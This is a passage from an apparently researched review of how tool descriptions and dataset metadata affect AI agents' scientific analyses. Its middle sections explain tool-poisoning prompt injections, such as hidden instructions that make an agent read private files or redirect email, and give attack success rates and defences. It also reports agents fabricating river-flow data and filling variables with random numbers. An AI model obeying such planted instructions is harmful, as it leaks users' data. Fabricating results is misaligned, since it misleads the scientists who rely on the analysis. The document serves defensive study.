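*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information that is not good enough for the task, without adequate notice to either the agent or the user. By this definition, the service in Ye and Dang's example could have avoided a silent failure by warning that it had ignored the range.

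Differences between database versions can also cause errors. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, to find out why answers disagreed. Recurring causes included statistical results that depended on the database version and misread fields in result tables. If a tool always queries the latest release and its description omits this, an agent reproducing a 2022 analysis can get a different answer without making any mistake of its own.

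Information can also get lost after a tool returns it. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) passed 18 prepared results through four frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In 13 cases, a framework did not preserve a distinction that other software might need, such as whether a field was absent or explicitly empty. In a scientific result, an absent field might mean that nobody took the measurement, while an empty one might mean that the instrument failed. Google's framework passed all the main tests. Patodiya did not run any models, so it is unclear how often such losses would change an answer.

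### How common the defects are

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,831 Model Context Protocol servers in March 2025. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, compared the tool descriptions with the underlying code and listed the problems, which the team sorted into 18 categories under four headings. The table shows the nine most common categories.

| Heading | Defect | Cases |
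|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| Functionality | Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Functionality | No indication of when to use it | 2,972 |
| Functionality | Confusing indication of when to use it | 1,583 |
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Accuracy | Unclear limits on what the tool does | 1,137 |
| Completeness | No description of the returned values | 3,093 |
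| Completeness | No description of a parameter | 1,285 |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

Repeated names such as `read_file` are the most common defect, but they mainly make it harder to choose between tools. Wrong parameter meanings and undescribed results are more likely to cause a silent error once an agent has chosen a tool. Wang and colleagues treat their figures as counts of servers in some places and of tools in others, so the figures are hard to convert to percentages. Any mistakes by GPT-4o mini also affect these counts. The study is a snapshot, so it can't show how many descriptions went out of date when someone changed the code.

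Hasan and colleagues studied 856 tools on 103 servers. Three language models scored each tool's description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 on any quality counted as a "smell", the software engineers' term for a sign of poor design. At least one smell appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. The most common was a failure to state the tool's limitations (89.8%), followed by missing advice on when and how to use it (89.3%) and poorly explained parameters (84.3%). Servers run by companies such as GitHub and PayPal did not score significantly better than those run by volunteers.

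The 97.1% may include many tools that don't mislead agents, because the scoring rules ask for at least three or four sentences and for examples of use, and a simple tool may need neither. The same caution applies to *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026), which checked 238 skill files, the written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Over 99% broke at least one of 26 rules that the team had derived from published advice.

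*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this subjectivity by counting which fields developers had filled in. The researchers connected to 100 servers from GitHub, which together offered 1,856 tools.

| Field | Tools that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and input schema | 1,856 | 100% |
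| Annotations about the tool's behaviour | 325 | 17.5% |
| Output schema | 234 | 12.6% |
| Title for human readers | 160 | 8.6% |

About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, in 15 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). Parameter descriptions were more thorough, and 77% included constraints such as the required format. Agents therefore usually get more guidance on a tool's inputs than on its outputs. An output schema would only partly close that gap, because it can omit units. Only four of the 100 servers were for research, so the survey is weak evidence about scientific tools.

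Scientific servers can have many tools to describe. *SCP* (2025), which presents a network of scientific agents, lists 96 tools for the genome database Ensembl, 58 for ChEMBL, 52 for NCBI, 39 for PubChem and 23 for UniProt. In Shi, Fu and colleagues' survey, a tool's description and parameter explanations averaged about 155 tokens. At that length, the text for these 268 tools would take up about 41,000 tokens before the user had asked anything. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that this text leaves less room in the context for the question, the model's reasoning and the results. Developers therefore have a reason to keep descriptions short, although some newer agents search for tools when they need them instead of loading every description.

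### Which tool the agent chooses

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the defects affect agents' choices. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or poor on one of the four headings and kept the other three constant. GPT-4o mini then chose a tool for each of 1,000 requests.

| Heading | Chosen with a good version | Chosen with a poor version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
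| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

Wang and colleagues describe these differences as selection failures, but every version of a server ran the same code. A badly described version would have given the same result as a well-described one if the agent had called it with the same arguments. The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini selects well-described tools more often, not that it uses them more accurately.

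In a second experiment, the team rewrote the description of one of five real servers that did the same job. The model then chose that server 72% of the time. Random choice would give 20%, but the team doesn't compare the 72% with how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Agents that prefer well-described tools may not choose the best ones, because a good description doesn't reliably indicate a good tool. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increase how often models use it. The developer of a poor climate dataset could therefore attract more agents than the developer of a good one by writing a better description, even without malicious intent.

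### What fuller descriptions gain and cost

Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search, and measured whether agents completed their tasks. Programs check the outcome of each task. The new descriptions covered each tool's purpose, when to use it, its limitations and its parameters, with examples from real calls.

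| Model | Tasks passed, original | Tasks passed, fuller | Average steps, original | Average steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area and got worse in four.

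For the first three models, however, the scores with the original descriptions came from the benchmark's creators, and Hasan and colleagues used a different web search tool, so some of the change could come from differences between the two sets of runs. They ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions. Its context was too small for all of the new text, so it received a shorter version without the parameter explanations or examples. With the new descriptions, it passed about 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02), and needed fewer steps. The evidence that better descriptions help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make agents slower.

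Longer descriptions can introduce new defects. The full description of the stock price tool, for example, contained a machine-written warning that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which doesn't specify what an agent should do. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 57.5% with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and the advice on use, but this difference is four tasks out of 40 and may be due to chance.

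### Whether the scientific answer is right

None of those tasks tested scientific analysis. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 403 Earth science tasks and 77 tools for weather records, satellite images, maps and simulations. It compared each agent's tool calls with a reference solution that people had checked, and counted a numerical answer as correct if it fell within a margin set for that quantity. The table shows five of the models.

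| Model | Matching tools | Matching arguments | Answers within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 39.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 51.3% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 46.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.9% | 54.1% | 9.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to wrong arguments and numerical errors, and less to tool choice. Wrong argument values, such as the wrong region, period or threshold, appeared in 69.5% to 96.8% of failed tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a wrong tool in only 27.5% of its failures.

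Other figures in the study suggest the opposite. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only about half of the reference tools. GPT-5.4 had the highest argument score but fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5.5, which had the lowest argument score of the five models. Across tasks, the numerical score correlated at 0.36 with tool choice and only 0.19 with arguments. One possible reason is that the argument score covers only calls that matched a reference tool. Another is that it may penalise harmless differences, such as a slightly larger box around the same city.

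The study also can't show how many of the wrong arguments came from poor descriptions, because every agent had the same tools and documentation. An agent could have misread the question or ignored a good description. *Agent Seer* (2026) hints that descriptions matter. It tested a pipeline that writes tool calls from tool specifications, mostly for software such as Git. The pipeline chose the right tools in 77% of cases but got all the arguments right in only 42%. Most of the argument failures were wrong values (223 cases), and only 11 were wrong names. Ambiguous optional parameters caused particular trouble.

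*GISAgentBench* (2026), which tested six models on map analysis, found a different pattern. Of 1,381 wrong results, 13.4% involved the wrong tool and only 7.8% an error inside a single call. Another 14.1% came from runs that did every required operation in a valid order but still gave a wrong output. Some of these may well be due to wrong arguments, because the analysts looked for causes in the sequence of tool names, which would not show a wrong longitude or unit. Even if all of them were, adding them to the single-call errors would give about 22%, far below the TerraBench figures. The two studies also count differently, since a TerraBench failure can have several causes.

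To isolate the effect of tool descriptions, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) changed the documentation agents received for real public services and then checked the agents' answers. In one test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, correctly named the filter for observations up to a certain date but gave the wrong date format. The agents answered wrongly in 34 of 35 runs.

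Because the defect was planted, this rate doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The agents are also hard to blame, since they used the format they had been given. A biologist with the same documentation would probably have made the same mistake, unless they repeated the request without the date and noticed that the count barely changed.

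## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and dataset metadata

In the iNaturalist test, the agents accepted a false statement about a date format. A description can also contain an instruction, which the agent may carry out. A *prompt injection* is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Tool poisoning* is a prompt injection in a tool description.

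### Why a model can take a description for an instruction

A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data. If a spreadsheet cell contains "print the table", a program that averages the column may stop with an error, but it won't print the table. A language model receives instructions and data as text in one context. Markers show which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to distinguish between them, but nothing guarantees that a model will. Software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that models will trust any source that can send them convincing text.

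*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, points out that the descriptions of a tool and its arguments are unrestricted free text. The protocol does not validate this text. Anyone who can edit it can influence the agent without changing any code.

Agents can't ignore every instruction in a description, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. The developer of a weather tool might write that the agent should look up the station number before requesting a temperature, and an agent that ignored this would make more mistakes. So the agent has to judge which instructions belong to the tool's normal use.

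The agent reads every tool description before it calls any tool, so a poisoned description can affect how it uses other tools, even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

### Three threats

Attackers can misuse a description in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Threat | Example with a rainfall tool | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hidden instruction | The description includes an instruction to send the user's unpublished data elsewhere | Read the full description |
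| Misleading description | The description presents a poor dataset as the most accurate one available | Compare the description with the code or data |
| Change after approval | The user approves an honest description, and the developer later adds an instruction | Compare the current description with the approved one |

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a misleading tool description. Two services offer agents up-to-date documentation for programmers. One service's description promises the "highest quality" results and strongly encourages agents to use it for any task involving code, so an agent may choose it even when the user has asked for the other service. It is unclear from the wording whether the developer meant to mislead agents or just to advertise, but the effect on the user is the same.

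A program can detect a changed description by storing a fingerprint of the approved text (a short code computed from every character) and comparing it with the current text's fingerprint at each connection. Legitimate edits, such as correcting a wrong unit, also change the fingerprint, so somebody still has to read the new version.

### From the first warning to MCPTox

The security company Invariant Labs gave the first public warning about tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The company connected Cursor, an AI coding tool, to a server offering a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions, and Cursor's agent followed them by reading private files and passing their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show everything the agent was about to send.

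In a second demonstration, the description of the same adding tool changed how the agent used a trusted email tool. The agent sent every message to the attacker, although the user named a different recipient. Invariant Labs also described how a developer could change a tool's description after the user approved it. These demonstrations showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it would.

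Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often these attacks succeed in *MCPTox*, using 1,348 test cases built from 353 tools on 45 real servers. In each case, the model received the server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless user request. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the hidden instruction.

The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The success rate also depended on what the hidden instruction did.

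| Effect of the hidden instruction | Average success |
|---|---|
| Replaces a request that matches the poisoned tool | 36.7% |
| Adds or substitutes an action when the user wants a different tool | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument in a call the user did want | 46.7% |

The last kind is the most worrying for data analysis. The agent calls the right tool for the right purpose, and only one value is wrong. A changed email address does harm immediately, but a changed region or date range in a climate request would give plausible results for the wrong place or period.

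The 36.5% success rate could understate the danger because the benchmark counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, even though the hidden text had influenced the model. Such cases made up 18.9% of the failures. The rate could also overstate the danger because the team recorded only the calls that models wrote and did not check whether those calls would have done any damage.

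Few models recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusal, at less than 3%. Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strongest for reasoning, which raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models they tested with and without it. The evidence for size is mixed, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8B in both modes.

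### Results for models of 2026

Some newer models resist these attacks much better. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026, each with 45 attacks and up to 12 frameworks. The agents actually ran the tools, and a separate server recorded any contact with the attacker's address. Most attacks used tool descriptions, and the rest used other channels, such as tool results. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 valid runs. The table shows ten of the models.

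| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models were much less vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this depends mainly on how much each company invests in training its models to resist attacks. They also note that their attacks derive from published ones, which some models may have learned to recognise in particular.

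These rates aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because the attacks, the surrounding software and the definition of success all differed. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% here, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model. The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is therefore weak evidence of progress. The rise in refusals is better evidence, because Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%) and cited the poisoned description.

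"Success" covers different degrees of harm. A planted secret is known to have reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. This is a minimum, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools that recorded them without sending anything.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those runs it identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway. GPT-5.5 likewise noticed the mismatched columns in the staff evaluation file but didn't act on the mismatch.

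Models that resist attacks don't seem to be better at catching ordinary defects. Claude Sonnet 5 was far less vulnerable than GPT-5.5 in this test, but it abstained less often on the damaged files in *TrustDABench*. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a scientist shouldn't assume that a secure model will also flag a duplicate column header.

Even a low rate can matter, because a poisoned description stays in place from one analysis to the next. If each analysis had an independent 1.5% chance of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in 100 analyses would be

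1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78%.

In practice the analyses wouldn't be independent. The 1.5% is an average over 45 attacks, and one attack might fail against a model every time while another succeeds repeatedly.

How often agents encounter poisoned descriptions is much less certain. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen servers. That is only four or five servers, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%, and some of those detections may have been false alarms.

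### Two defences

The system that Ye and colleagues built, TRUSTDESC, discards the developer's description and writes a new one from the tool's code. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually run and leaves out the rest.
2. It removes the programmers' comments, and a language model writes a description of what the code does.
3. An agent tries out the claims in the description, and the system deletes any that turn out to be false.

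The last step matters because language models make mistakes when they read code. The draft description of a tool that writes formulas into Excel claimed that it would add a missing equals sign automatically. The trial run produced an error, and the system corrected the description.

Ye's team tested the system on 52 tools with 208 tasks. An agent completed 175 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 182.5 with the new ones, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have given those descriptions a slight advantage. Still, the result suggests that replacing the descriptions loses little accuracy. Each new description cost about 1.3 cents with the cheapest commercial model.

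The team tested security on seven published attacks, five with explicit instructions and two with misleading claims. None of the harmful wording survived in the new descriptions, but with only seven attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 35%. The method also needs the tool's source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious, so it can't protect users of a remote service whose code they can't inspect.

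MindGuard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *MINDGUARD*, leaves the descriptions alone and inspects what influenced each decision. It uses *attention*, the weights with which a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it produces the next. When an agent calls a tool, the call should depend on the user's question and that tool's description. Strong influence from a tool that the agent isn't calling is suspicious. For each such tool, MindGuard calculates

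ratio = influence of the unused tool / (influence of the question + influence of the called tool).

Suppose the question has an influence of 0.5, the called tool 0.4 and an unused tool 0.05. The ratio is 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.06. If the influences were instead 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio would be 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. MindGuard raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and names the tool responsible.

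In tests on small open models, mostly with attacks from *MCPTox*, MindGuard classified an average of 95.3% of calls correctly. When it detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time. It added less than a second to each call.

The 95.3% is hard to interpret on its own because, for several of the models, most of the calls were harmless. With Qwen3-8B in its non-reasoning mode, only 68 of 812 calls were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 91.6% of the time. MindGuard reached 98.8%. At a threshold of 0.9, it caught 62 of the 68 poisoned calls and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others.

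False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. With reasoning on, MindGuard caught 87.4% of the poisoned calls and raised false alarms on 0.4% of calls in clean contexts. If one call in 1,000 were poisoned, 10,000 calls would produce about nine correct alarms and 40 false ones.

MindGuard also needs access to the model's internal calculations. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that uses Claude or GPT over the internet does not, so the company that runs the model would have to install MindGuard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't strictly show what caused a decision, and they don't claim to guarantee detection. These two defences, like the others researchers have tested, reduce the risk but don't remove it.

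### Why a filter for commands cannot catch a false unit

The simplest defence is a program that scans each description for suspicious instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged nine of 125 legitimate descriptions, six of which just included advice to use a different tool for certain jobs.

Such a filter is no help with a false unit. Suppose that two tools both have the description "Returns daily rainfall in millimetres". One does return millimetres, and the other returns inches. The two descriptions are identical, so any filter that reads only the description must treat them the same way. In symbols,

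P(flagged | false unit) = P(flagged | true unit).

The filter can't tell the two tools apart, so it can only block both or accept both. Improving the filter doesn't help, because whether the description is false depends on the data. Detecting a false description requires comparing it with something else, such as the tool's code, a second source or the rainfall values.

The two more sophisticated defences partly share this difficulty. TRUSTDESC would correct the unit if the code converted from inches, but code that only passes on numbers from a file may contain no clue to the unit. MindGuard would not flag the description, because it treats influence from the called tool's own description as normal.

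A related experiment on email, web and coding agents suggests that this gap is serious. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions at 0.7% or less. Against the same defences, attacks that disguised false data as trusted metadata succeeded up to 50% of the time.

If a description gives a false unit, the agent will make the same silent error whether a saboteur or a careless developer wrote it.

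### Instructions in datasets, papers and files

An agent reads a dataset's column names, codebook and sample values in the same context as tool descriptions, so a dataset could contain a prompt injection too. Legitimate codebooks also contain instructions, for example to exclude samples contaminated in the laboratory, so an agent can't safely ignore every instruction in a dataset.

The evidence varies from actual incidents to untested ideas.

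| Where the text is | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| README files of software projects | Agents often followed instructions planted in 500 files | Shown in tests |
| Other files in software projects, including repository metadata | Researchers documented a flaw in GitHub Copilot | Shown |
| Academic papers | Some researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers | Real incidents |
| Metadata of business documents | A security company described an example with a supplier's quote | Reported by a vendor |
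| Comments field of a medical image | Somebody designed a test scenario | Plausible |
| README files of datasets | Researchers named them as a risk | Plausible |
| Column names, dataset cards and headers of scientific files | Agents read them as text | Plausible |

README files are plain text files that explain how to install and use software. They are the closest tested case to dataset documentation, and many datasets include one. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that in many cases agents carried out the planted instruction during setup, even when it was only a small part of the file. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) lists dataset README files, papers and software bug reports as ways for hidden instructions to reach research agents.

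*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites Maloyan and colleagues, who found that text in a project's files could make the coding agent GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands during routine work. Scientists use the same coding agents to analyse data, and a shared analysis project often holds code and data together.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that researchers embedded hidden prompts in their papers to obtain favourable reviews from AI systems. Someone with a commercial interest in a drug or a strong view on a disputed result might likewise want to influence how agents analyse a public dataset.

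It is less certain that instructions hidden in metadata fields work. SecurityWeek relays an example from the security company Bowbridge, in which an agent had to find the cheapest of several suppliers and one quote had a hidden instruction in its metadata. *DicomDoom* is a scenario for testing an agent that drafts radiology reports, in which the patient comments of a medical image contain a misleading prompt. A scenario like this shows what someone might try, but it is weak evidence that the attack works.

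*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens plans for writing genomes and refuses dangerous ones. Its developers added four kinds of injected text to four hazardous plans, and none of the 16 refusals changed to an approval. The program follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret text as language, so this was expected. The result supports leaving such decisions to a conventional program where possible, but it doesn't show how a language model would respond to the same plans.

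None of the studies covered here planted an instruction in a column name, a dataset card (a page that describes a dataset) or the header of a scientific file and measured whether an agent's analysis changed. An instruction in a codebook might work more or less often than one in a tool description, so success rates for tool descriptions don't transfer directly. *MCPTox* moved instructions written for tool results into tool descriptions, and two versions of Qwen3-8B followed them almost 0% of the time, so the place and the wording matter.

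### Whether this route is overlooked

Security researchers no longer overlook tool descriptions. In April 2025 Beurer-Kellner, in *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), called them an "underappreciated" route for prompt injection, and that was fair at the time. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) says research on tool poisoning grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now includes tool poisoning in its list for the Model Context Protocol, and the US National Security Agency has published a warning about deploying the protocol.

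Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against poisoned tool descriptions in any of the frameworks they tested. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. One organisation replied that its library should pass descriptions on exactly as it received them. Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes tool servers as trusted. Microsoft's position is reasonable if users connect only to servers they have vetted, but many users install tools they have never inspected.

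The research also concentrates on explicit instructions, which are easier to recognise and count. Ye and colleagues argue that existing defences do little against misleading descriptions, and Choi and colleagues call the injection of false data underexplored. Misleading descriptions and false data are the threats most similar to the accidental defects that cause silent errors.

The claim of neglect is more plausible for scientific metadata, but harder to establish. The FAIR principles date from 2016, before language models read metadata for scientists, but some newer standards are meant for agents. *Croissant Baker* (2026), for instance, cites an announcement that calls version 1.1 of Croissant, a standard for describing machine-learning datasets, "agent-ready". The archive audits described earlier counted missing, inconsistent and false labels, but none looked for text aimed at a model.

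That is suggestive, but it isn't a survey of what repositories do. Some may scan their records for injected instructions without saying so publicly. A repository that hosts only tables of numbers also has less free text to check than one that accepts long descriptions from anyone with an account.

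## Checks, validated tools and better metadata: what reduces the errors

Better prompts and newer models reduced agents' errors in the neuroscience conversions but did not eliminate them. Another approach is to stop the agent from writing any analysis code. The agent that left out the land weighting in its river-basin analysis was part of an experiment on this approach.

### Validated tools in hydrology

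Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, gave six language models seven tasks on the output of E3SM, a US climate model. The tasks ranged from summarising river flow at six gauges to a 23-step comparison of the water cycle in six river basins. In one condition, the models wrote their own Python code, and in the other they could only select and connect tools from a set of 24 written by experts. Each model received the same information about the data in both conditions and attempted every task four times per condition.

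When a run crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to fix the problem. The table shows the outcomes of the 168 runs in each condition. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched a reference analysis exactly.

| Outcome | Own code | Own code, after repairs | Tools | Tools, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
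| Obviously wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash or missing output | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

With the tools, 82% of first attempts were correct, compared with 5% without them. The drop in silent errors matters more to a scientist, who would discard crashes and absurd results anyway. When the models wrote their own code, 27 of the 36 plausible-looking first results (75%) were wrong, compared with 8 of 145 (6%) when they used the tools.

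Repairs made the first of these figures worse, raising it to 81%. An error message helps a model fix whatever stopped the program, but not a missing weight or a wrong unit later in the program. Of the 61 programs the models got running again, 39 produced a silent error and only six were correct.

Most of the silent errors in the models' own code involved units, weighting or the choice of method. For instance, several models converted the units of the simulated data but not those of the observations. The models had descriptions of the data but didn't always use them. The tools do the conversion and weighting automatically, so a model that calls the right tool can't skip either step.

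The rise from 5% to 82% is weaker evidence about unused documentation than it seems. The tools led to 128 more correct runs, 88 fewer crashes and only 19 fewer silent errors. Most of the gain therefore came from the models no longer having to write code that runs.

In the public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee asked whether exact matching counted rounding differences and valid alternative methods as silent errors. The referee also noted that if the reference analyses used the same tools, a fault in a tool would go unnoticed. Both problems would make the tools look better than they are, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

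The tools still depended on their own metadata. During development, one tool's description listed several datasets on evapotranspiration (water that returns to the air from soil and plants) without naming the variables inside the files, and every model guessed the wrong variable. Zhou and colleagues cut the list to one dataset per quantity and added the variable's name, which solved the problem for all the models. They report what happened before and after the change but don't give counts.

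All eight silent errors with the tools came from one small model, o4-mini. It repeatedly turned "1985–1989" into a list containing only 1985 and 1989, so the tool used two years of data instead of five. A tool that took a first and last year as inputs might have prevented this.

This remedy takes work from experts. The 24 tools contain about 5,000 lines of code, although adding an existing script takes only 10 to 15 lines of description. The tools also need maintenance, because if a new version of the climate model changes its variable names or output, a tool may keep running and give wrong results, the same problem that stale metadata causes. If no tool covers a question, the agent has to write its own code or give up.

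Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KISS*, found a similar benefit in another hydrology test. Ten agents were given a package of tested tools, written procedures and troubleshooting notes, and had to simulate river flow in three Chinese basins. Their success rates over 3,000 trials ranged from 33% to 84%. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet both reached 84% with the package, but without it Opus succeeded in four of ten runs and Sonnet in one of ten. Some agents without the package invented river-flow data and presented it as the simulation's output.

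A simulation counted as a success if it scored at least 0.2, which is a low bar on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the observed flow and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Li and colleagues also withheld the whole package at once, so their test can't separate the effect of the written procedures from that of the tools.

### AWARE: instructions that come with the data

Validated tools keep expert knowledge in one team's software. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that this knowledge should come with the data, so that any agent can use it. Their AWARE proposal has five requirements, and they sketch a machine-readable "contract" that would meet them for monthly sea surface temperatures from one simulation of the past climate.

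| Requirement | What the dataset needs | Entry in the sample contract |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Software can obtain the data and accept the licence without a person clicking through a website | The licence permits automatic retrieval |
| Well-described | Names, units, calendars, grids and known faults are in a standard form that software can check | The years 1850 to 1870 contain an artificial drift, so remove them or correct for it |
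| Auditable | An exact version, its history and the papers that used it | A version number, a checksum and a link to citations |
| Recipe-equipped | Instructions that a program can run to load and handle the data | Load the file of cell areas as well; an average needs those areas and an ocean mask |
| Epistemically labelled | The kind of evidence the data are, and what they can validly be compared with | This is free-running model output; don't compare it with observations year by year |

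The last entry concerns free-running simulations, which are not tied to the weather that actually occurred. Such a simulation may produce El Niño events, the periodic warmings of the Pacific, as often as the real ocean does, but in different years. In one of the group's logged incidents, an agent first ranked climate models on how well they matched each year's records, which penalised good models for timing they were never meant to reproduce. Ordinary data files contain no warning against this comparison.

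AWARE mainly addresses missing and ambiguous metadata, and its version numbers help with stale metadata. It is weaker against wrong metadata, because checking that a declared unit is valid doesn't show that the numbers are in that unit. A false entry in a contract could also mislead every agent that relies on it.

Existing standards cover some of this information. The Climate and Forecast conventions, which climate scientists use for their data files, cover each variable's identity, units, calendar and grid. A file can also name the separate file that holds its cell areas. But archives fill in these fields unevenly, the conventions don't specify how to find the cell-area file, and some simulations don't have one.

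*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks creators to supply the context of their data in prose for human readers. Croissant is a machine-readable format that lets machine-learning software load a dataset directly. Kuznetsov and colleagues say that AWARE deliberately reuses much of this work. Their main addition is a set of machine-enforceable rules on which uses and comparisons are valid.

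An agent can ignore a contract as easily as a codebook, so the proposal includes a program that inspects an agent's code before the code runs and rejects, for example, an unweighted global average. The group already uses checks of this kind. When downloads failed, some of its agents had filled variables with random numbers and named them like climate model output. The checker now blocks such code, and the rule has been triggered in practice.

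Nobody has yet tested AWARE as a whole. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a suitable experiment, in which the same agent would analyse a dataset with and without the contract, but they don't report having run it. They also match each of their 28 incidents to a requirement or check that might have helped. This is weak evidence that AWARE works, because the proposal was based partly on those incidents.

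Archives and the scientists who produce data would have to do the work of improving metadata, but most of the benefit would go to other people. To make one archive searchable in plain language, a team had to rewrite 1,768 terse descriptions, partly by inferring what the producers had meant. Kuznetsov and colleagues want long-term funding for such work instead of short project grants. They note that archives already spend time answering the same questions from users, so a long-term contract would recover some of its cost.

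### Agents propose, code verifies, people decide

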